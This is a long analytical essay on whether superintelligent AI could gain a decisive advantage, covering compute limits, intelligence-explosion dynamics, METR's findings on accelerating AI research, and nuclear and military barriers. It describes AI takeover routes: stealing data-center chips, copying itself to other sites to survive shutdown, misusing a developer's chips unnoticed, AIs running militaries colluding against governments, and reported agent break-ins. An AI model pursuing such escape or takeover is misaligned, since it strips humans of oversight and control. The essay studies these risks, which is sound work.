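The brain's computing power is hard to estimate because neurons don't work in FLOPs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Most of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17. At 10^15, a gigawatt site of 700,000 chips running at full rated speed could match 700,000 brains. At 10^13 it could match 70 million, and at 10^17 it could match 7,000.

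Using the middle estimate of the brain's computing, 10^15 FLOP per second, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 AI workers, compared with 7 million from counting tokens. The results differ because GPT-5 needs 200 to 1,200 times less computing than the brain estimate to produce words as fast as a person thinks. Neither result is clearly right, because the brain also sees, moves the body and keeps learning, and GPT-5 can't do everything a person can. A system that could replace people completely might need more computing than today's models.

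Computers could become far more efficient than the brain. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Suppose, for illustration, that each FLOP erases 1,000 bits. A gigawatt could then supply about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP per second, half a million times as much as the 700,000 chips. That would match 350 billion brains on Carlsmith's middle figure. Even this isn't an absolute limit, because a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy.

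In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of any computer. Quantum mechanics limits a computer to 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter with all its mass available as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a computer would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, and no one knows how to build or control one.

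Genewein and colleagues list Landauer's principle among the limits that would bind any superintelligence, along with the speed of light, Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can compute, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits in a finite space with finite energy. They also list mathematical limits. No computer can solve certain problems, and others take impossibly long by known methods. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 500 million times the age of the universe to try every possible 256-bit encryption key, even if each key took only one operation. A superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the encryption or steal the key instead.

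These limits are so far above present technology that they help little in predicting the next few years. They are consistent with either ten times or ten thousand times as many AI copies in 2030. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is also hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure aging.

The physical limit on energy is also far off. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the Earth receives about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, or 170 million gigawatts. If data centers' energy use grew by 15% a year, close to the pace the International Energy Agency projects, it would take about a century to reach that level. Waste heat would become a problem long before then if the energy came from fusion or fossil fuels. Physics therefore leaves room for a vast superintelligence,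 but a project trying to outgrow its rivals by 2030 has to connect its data centers to an existing power grid, such as the one in Texas.

### Who owns the machines

World totals overstate what any one AI could use, because thousands of companies and governments own the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Others own much of that computing power, including the New Carlisle site. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers may have a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on total chip production, which the industry could speed up only by raising its investment well above the current rate of nearly $1 trillion a year.

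An AI with no hardware of its own has to rent it, receive it from an owner, or take it. Renting could work on a moderate scale. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. An AI that found customers could use the difference to pay for more copies. But at GPT-5's estimated cost, running a million human-equivalent workers around the clock would cost between $9 billion and $88 billion a year, and a customer of that size would attract attention. The AI would also have to compete for chips. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as supply, though it considers these estimates very uncertain.

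An AI's owner might give it the computing power it needs. A developer that uses AI for its own research already assigns many chips to running copies of it. The AI would then legitimately have more computing power than it could easily steal. It could use the chips for its own ends only if the developer failed to notice what the copies were doing.

AIs have already gained access to computers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). But breaking into a computer does not necessarily provide enough computing power to run many copies of an AI.

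Ordinary computers would be little use for that. A model the size of Kimi takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would have to be split across about 32 laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory each. If every handoff between laptops took 20 milliseconds over the internet, one token would take 0.64 seconds, and each copy would think at about a fifth of human speed. The laptops could run several copies at once, but a superintelligence fighting the world at that speed would lack one of its main advantages. It could use a smaller model, but it would lose some ability and much of its stored knowledge.

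Data-center chips would be much better. A thousand stolen GB300s could run 57,000 copies of an efficient model, or perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 of a leading one. This is far too few to rival humanity in numbers, but it might still be enough for a major strategic advantage, since a few thousand copies working around the clock as expert hackers or weapons designers could do catastrophic damage. The chips would draw about 2 megawatts, and their owner would have good reason to investigate because they would stop earning money.

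The largest data centers are few and impossible to hide, and their owners can switch them off. But a 500-gigabyte model takes less than seven minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so an AI that already had access to suitable chips elsewhere could survive the loss of its original site. To stop it, the owners of all the sites with copies would have to find the copies and shut them down at about the same time. They might also hesitate, because by then the copies could be doing much of their companies' work.

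## Whether AI can keep improving without new chips

An AI that already works in its developer's research department may not need to steal chips or wait for new ones. It can try to improve the software instead, so that the same chips run more or better copies, which can then do the next round of research. If progress kept accelerating this way on the same number of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson explain why it would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that had to wait for factories.

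### When progress speeds itself up

If a developer halves the computation needed to run its AI, the same data center can run twice as many AI researchers. They will find the next improvement sooner unless it is much harder to find. Later improvements usually are harder to find, because people tend to find the easy ones first.

One number, r, captures which effect wins. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles:

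software efficiency = constant × (total research so far)^r

If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is exactly 1, doublings keep arriving at the same pace. Below 1, each takes longer than the last, although the AI is still improving itself. The table shows how long a 100-fold gain in efficiency would take if AIs did all the research and the first doubling took six months:

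| r | Time to a 100-fold gain | Time for the next doubling after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 18 months | 18 days |
| 3 | 15 months | 8 days |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. With r at 1.2, the 100-fold gain comes only ten months sooner than with r at 1. With r at 2, progress looks unremarkable for most of a year and then becomes extremely fast. Under the formula, infinitely many more doublings would follow within two months of the 100-fold gain. The formula has to fail before those two months are over, because no chip can do an infinite amount of useful work.

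Nobody knows how far away that limit is. One estimate relies on Chinchilla scaling, the research behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts it. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle such questions.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden combined three uncertain quantities: how much full automation would initially speed up research, how quickly returns would diminish, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. At three years of progress per year, a six-month lead would be worth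 18 months of ordinary AI progress.

### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

The table leaves out the computing that research needs. An AI researcher with a promising idea has to train a model to find out whether it works. The data center that sustained 10^20 FLOP per second in the reading example would need almost 12 days for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. In a year it could do 32 such runs, or about 3,200 runs that each used a hundredth of the computation, and a million AI researchers would have to share them.

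How much extra researchers would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about 5% more compute per researcher with an elasticity of 0.5, and about 20% more with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of zero, it will use the two in a fixed ratio whatever their prices.

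Economists often describe research input with this formula, here with equal weights on compute and labor:

research input = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labor^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. Start with both inputs at 1 and keep compute there. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1, and the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows. What remains is (½)^(−1) = 2, so unlimited labor can only double the pace of research. If σ is 0.8, then p is −¼ and the ceiling is (½)^(−4) = 16. At exactly 1, the formula turns into the square root of compute times labor, which has no ceiling.

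| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Even without a ceiling, an explosion isn't guaranteed. At an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input only about 1.4-fold, so progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 2. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labor works well enough that r only has to exceed 1, as in the simple case.

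If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, growth can accelerate without end only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. A temporary burst of progress is still possible even if limited compute caps the pace of research. A lab that did research at even eight times the normal pace for six months would end up three and a half years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, minus any progress lost because ideas got harder to find.

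Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity. They put together 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with estimates of each company's staff, pay, chip prices and research compute. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more of it per researcher. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling.

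Whitfill and Wu's second version accounted for the growth of models. A lab with bigger models needs bigger experiments, so they counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

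Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first version depends on how the cost of compute is calculated. When they used another method, the elasticity fell to 0.89. With equal weights, that gives a ceiling of about 325 times, though this is too high to matter much in practice.

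Which of the two versions is right depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a lab could learn everything it needed from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, it could do a thousand times as many with the same compute. If AIs also kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the shortage of compute would ease as they improved.

Tillman and Davidson discuss an obstacle to this, which is that some of the most important inventions in AI help only at large scale. Their examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which lets a model use only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, the same amount at 10^22, and half as much at 10^24. The data center in the example can do the smallest run in one second, so AI researchers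 could try 30 million designs a year at that size, but they would reject this one. They would recognize its value at 10^24, but they could do only 3,200 of those runs a year. A better researcher might notice that the new design's disadvantage shrank as the runs grew, and predict that it would save compute in larger ones.

Training data could also run short. Davidson thinks this wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, and neither would AI performing worse in the real world than in the lab. His argument is strongest for mathematics and programming, where an AI can use compute to generate data by setting itself problems and checking its own answers. This data wouldn't teach it about particular factories or people, so an intelligence explosion might produce a superhuman AI researcher that still had a lot to learn about the world outside the data center.

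People may be the scarce input if AI can do only part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts human labor as one of four possible bottlenecks, along with compute for experiments, for running AIs and for training them. For the human part, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research capacity that unlimited compute could give:

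maximum capacity = human labor ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is now the elasticity between tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is zero, capacity rises tenfold, because everybody moves to the remaining tenth. If σ is 0.5, it rises 100-fold. At 99%, the two figures become 100 and 10,000. The last few tasks that people have to do can therefore matter more than all the progress made in automating the others.

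### The skeptics

Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, rejects the simple argument that automating 90% of research would make progress ten times as fast and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. He says that in 2024 his teams were short of chips and the networks to connect them, rather than engineers. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his interview, he estimates that labs now use their chips for discovery at about 35% of the best possible efficiency, and that full automation could raise this to 90%.

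Going from 35% to 90% would be a gain of about 2.6 times, while going from 90% to 99% would add only another tenth. McGrew compares the first jump to the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o3, one of the early models that reason at length before they answer. He thinks developers would then be short of hardware again.

Like Luuk's, this ceiling is the efficiency of a near-perfect researcher divided by that of present researchers. In the formula with equal weights, it corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.58. But a lab that made this gain once, getting 2.6 times as much out of every chip, would keep making discoveries 2.6 times as fast until they became harder to find, and some of them would reduce the computing needed for later experiments. The 35% is also a judgment, since nobody knows what perfect use of the chips would look like. If an AI found a way to get four times as much out of each chip,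 McGrew's ceiling would prove too low, because on his figures even perfect use would be only 2.9 times as efficient as present practice.

In September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, that puts k between about 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement of 10 units would lead to 1 or 2 more, and those to a fraction of a unit, for a total of between 11 and 12.5.

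Naam argues that developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace of progress, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also thinks high test scores overstate how much AI helps with real research. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published evidence that progress was accelerating, though not that the acceleration was runaway.

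### What METR found at Anthropic

A small team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

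The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than messy ones.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this conclusion. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

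Some of the acceleration had causes other than AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models like o3. People could have invented these models without much help from AI. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

If AI has really doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling:

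1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If only the software speeds up, it has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software takes both labor and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speedup may be about ten times.

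Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra says this is like living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' speed, provided the code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

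If Cotra's figures are right, the elasticity is probably higher than 0.5, because at 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labor could make software improve three times as fast. Ten times the labor gives a speedup of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.8 and 3.2 at an elasticity of 1. METR's data are far too noisy to distinguish these two cases, even though more labor can never give a speedup above 16 in the first and can raise it without limit in the second. Anthropic could be at the start of an explosion or in a burst that will fade when the experiments run short, and its progress so far would look about the same either way.

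Tadepalli suspects that experiments have already mattered more than METR's estimate implies. A lab whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs quadruple, progress quadruples, with labor contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Once Tadepalli accounts for the growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that judgment doesn't cover the chips that run experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a lab that could get no new chips would lose much of the speedup.

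### What forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's findings to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

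All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

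| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four rely on recent data from or about Anthropic. The first date is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. It moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the speedup to be 1.2 in May 2026, because the forecast had previously been based on faster growth.

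In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same evidence more cautiously and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure as those abilities grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

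### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Even a reliable measurement of speed wouldn't settle whether the loop sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research that works like k in Yudkowsky's reactor, with the threshold again at 1:

R = (research gain from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

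In the simplest version of the model, a bigger budget speeds everything up but doesn't change R. A lab can therefore double its pace while its R stays below 1, and another lab's R can pass 1 without anyone noticing for a while.

The time it takes to develop each new system also limits how fast AI can improve. If R is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't double more often than every six months, however much research the lab does. For a takeoff to happen within days, AI would have to shorten the cycle, including the weeks it takes to train a large model.

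Burtsev compares several strengths of feedback, holding every other assumption fixed. Without feedback, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years. With weak feedback that briefly lifts R above 1, it takes 11.8 years, and with the strongest feedback it takes less than six months. The inputs are illustrative, and Burtsev set the underlying pace to match surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, so the comparison is more useful than the dates.

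R can also exceed 1 for a whole industry when it is below 1 for every company in it, because one company's improvements help the others, whose discoveries then help the first. In Burtsev's example, the passage to superintelligence takes 2.8 years in an open industry and 6.1 years when labs share little. This matters for decisive strategic advantage because a takeoff that depends on sharing can be fast without leaving anyone far ahead.

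### How long superintelligence might wait for hardware

Software might reach superintelligence on paper before there are enough chips to run it. Burtsev calls the spare capacity physical headroom. It is the compute available when software first reaches human level, divided by the compute that human-level AI needs. In the paper's illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and supply grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or 28%. The wait is then

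years = ln(100 ÷ headroom) ÷ 0.25

With just enough compute for human-level AI, the headroom is 1 and the hardware for superintelligence takes 18.4 years. Burtsev doesn't give this figure, but it follows from the assumptions, and the paper's three cases fit the same formula. With a headroom of 8, the hardware takes 10.1 years and causes no delay, because the software takes 11.8 years in that scenario. With a headroom of 2, the hardware takes 15.6 years and delays superintelligence by almost four years. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough compute even for human-level AI, which arrives about a year late. Superintelligence follows 18.4 years after that.

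Burtsev presents both the 100-fold requirement and the growth rate as assumptions, and the wait depends heavily on them. This table starts from a headroom of 1:

| Compute needed, relative to human-level AI | Supply grows 28% a year | Supply grows 3.3-fold a year | Supply grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.2 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 18.4 years | 3.9 years | 2 years |
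| 1,000 times | 27.6 years | 5.8 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 36.8 years | 7.7 years | 4 years |

The middle column uses the growth in the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. The last column also assumes that software needs a third as much compute each year as the year before, about the recent rate. Burtsev's 28% is closer to the growth of data centers' electricity use, so the 18-year wait would apply if chip production slowed sharply. That could happen if investors stopped paying for the expansion or a war cut off the supply of chips.

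Without new chips, all further improvement would have to come from better software. According to the first table in this section, a 100-fold gain would take between 15 months and nine years, depending on r, and longer if too few experiments could be run. Even 15 months would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. A fast takeoff would require an AI already close to superintelligence or a large stock of idle chips.

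A developer can give its best AI more compute without new chips by diverting chips that serve customers. If that AI had been running on a tenth of the developer's chips, diverting the rest would give it ten times the compute. If chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year and superintelligence needs 100 times the compute the AI started with, this would cut the wait from 3.9 years to 1.9. A rival with identical software but no chips to divert would reach superintelligence about two years later.

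## Whether an AI could overcome armed states

If a developer reached superintelligence two years before its rivals, nine countries would still have nuclear weapons. To dominate the world, the developer or its AI would have to keep those countries from using their roughly 12,000 warheads, some of which are on submarines that are very hard to find. It would also have to defeat or win over armies with millions of soldiers, and keep control of its data centers, the power plants that supply them and the people who maintain both.

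### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons deter an attack if the attacker expects its victim to strike back even after the worst possible first strike. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, deterrence requires that the victim's leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, that enough of their weapons survive, and that the attacker cares about the damage. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state, an AI would have to undermine at least one of these conditions.

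An attacker that goes after the weapons themselves has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one:

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The attacker's odds would be better if all the warheads shared a flaw, because exploiting it could stop them all. But if the attacker were wrong about the flaw, all of them might get through.

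Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a superintelligence could overcome armed states. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. But the other 1% is about three weapons, which could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

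An AI might be harder to deter than a government, since it has no citizens to protect. But it would still need data centers and electricity, and a nuclear war would destroy much of both.

### What a lead of decades is worth in war

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but a US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

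Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, which fits his view that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. He also thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves very rapidly. For six months to equal 25 years, however, military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as normal, and armies would have to receive the new weapons within those six months. He suggests that superhuman hacking could get around this because it needs little manufacturing.

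The Gulf War also gives reasons for doubt. The coalition already owned its better weapons, and it still took about half a year to move them into place. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years because the coalition chose not to march on Baghdad. When the United States occupied the country in 2003, it spent years fighting insurgents whose weapons were far worse. Surveillance and robot police might make an occupation easier, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the occupier would have to build them in large numbers first.

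In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly write that a country that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, and that this "strategic monopoly" could let it reshape world affairs on its own terms. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this kind of view the dominance doctrine. They point out that it assumes people can control the superintelligence they build, and that even the winning state might become unstable internally.

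Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't recommend that a country try to win this way. They argue that rivals who see a monopoly coming would have strong reason to sabotage or bomb the leading AI project first, and that today's data centers are easy targets. Israel set a precedent in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor for fear that Iraq would build a bomb. But Iraq could do little in return, whereas the United States and China could do each other enormous harm. Rivals would also have to notice in time, which would be difficult if the leader made its gains within a few months by improving software in existing data centers.

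### How states could hand AI the means

An AI would not have to defeat a military that already depended on it. In *Could a company overpower nations*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that countries will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as attackers can discover them. Eventually every military would depend on AI for defense against the others.

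Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects something similar. He told Rodriguez that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from their decisions, but competition may push them to, because combat could become too fast and complex for people to follow.

Cotra sees a danger in states relying on AIs to run their militaries. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals of their own, they might cooperate against both governments, even if those goals differed, as long as each preferred a share of power to none. Their cooperation would remove one of the main obstacles a small project faces, the possibility that the rest of the world might unite against it.

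An obedient AI could also be dangerous. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, police and soldiers might have to rely on that company completely, and the company could train the AI to obey its chief executive ahead of the government. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would check that they complied. Selling these models would shrink the company's lead, but it would also let criminals and hostile states buy better AI.

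A company would still have to get past its own government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its owners. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. nonplus acknowledges that these numbers are mostly gut estimates, but they make sense because someone who already commands an army has one fewer obstacle to overcome.

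Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, suggest that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to take over the leading country first. Whoever did that would then control its army and nuclear weapons, and would need to overcome only the other countries.

### Christiano's assessment in 2026

Christiano argued in 2014 that a small project could rarely outweigh the world, but he now thinks an AI takeover could happen soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned in September of a "meaningful risk" that fast progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

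He gives several reasons. AI companies are automating their own research, which could make their systems improve very rapidly. He doubts that the companies' risk assessments are mature enough to show when something starts to go wrong. Their security is too weak to keep secrets from a determined government, so if a company paused for safety, someone might steal its AI and continue developing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he thinks the companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

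His estimates imply that he doesn't expect armies to be much protection. He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of being built within a year if nobody slows down, and puts the risk of takeover in that year at 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that a superintelligence built that year would take over before the year ended. The implied chance must be higher than 30%, because his 10% also allows for developers slowing down.

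*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario Christiano has in mind, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government.

Christiano's position has changed less than it seems. In 2014 he already accepted that a very fast jump in capability would probably be decisive, and he now thinks such a jump is likely enough to plan for. The swarm in his scenario also starts with a large company's computers and then takes over what others have built. It therefore doesn't have to compete with the world economy from outside, and doesn't need the 10,000-fold gain in productivity that he calculated for a small team.

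He has also lost some of his confidence that people would be ready. In a comment to Grace's reading group, he wrote that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because it was completely unprepared. He said he would be "quite surprised" if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. His complaints about security and risk assessment suggest that it is still largely true.

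### Steckler's objections

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes recent break-ins by AI agents seriously but doubts that they are a step toward AI overthrowing governments by force. He once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

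He argues that an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, get armies to stand down, or do some combination of these. Taking over existing weapons would be hard because people operate most of them, keep them under guard and don't connect them to the internet. The United States has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and hundreds of warships. Even its "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow software, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

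An AI could take over such a force only if the military first replaced much of its equipment with machines that don't exist yet. Steckler thinks this would take a long time, because the military is slow to adopt even technology that is available and better. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

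Building an arsenal would take automated factories, or a great many people willing to make weapons for an AI. The estimates of industrial growth suggest that this could take years, and Steckler expects the world to become more alert to AI in the meantime. To make armies stand down, an AI would have to threaten or persuade their leaders, and their soldiers would have to obey. It might also seize something that made resistance too dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal.

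Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks a takeover is improbable because the AI would have to overcome so many.

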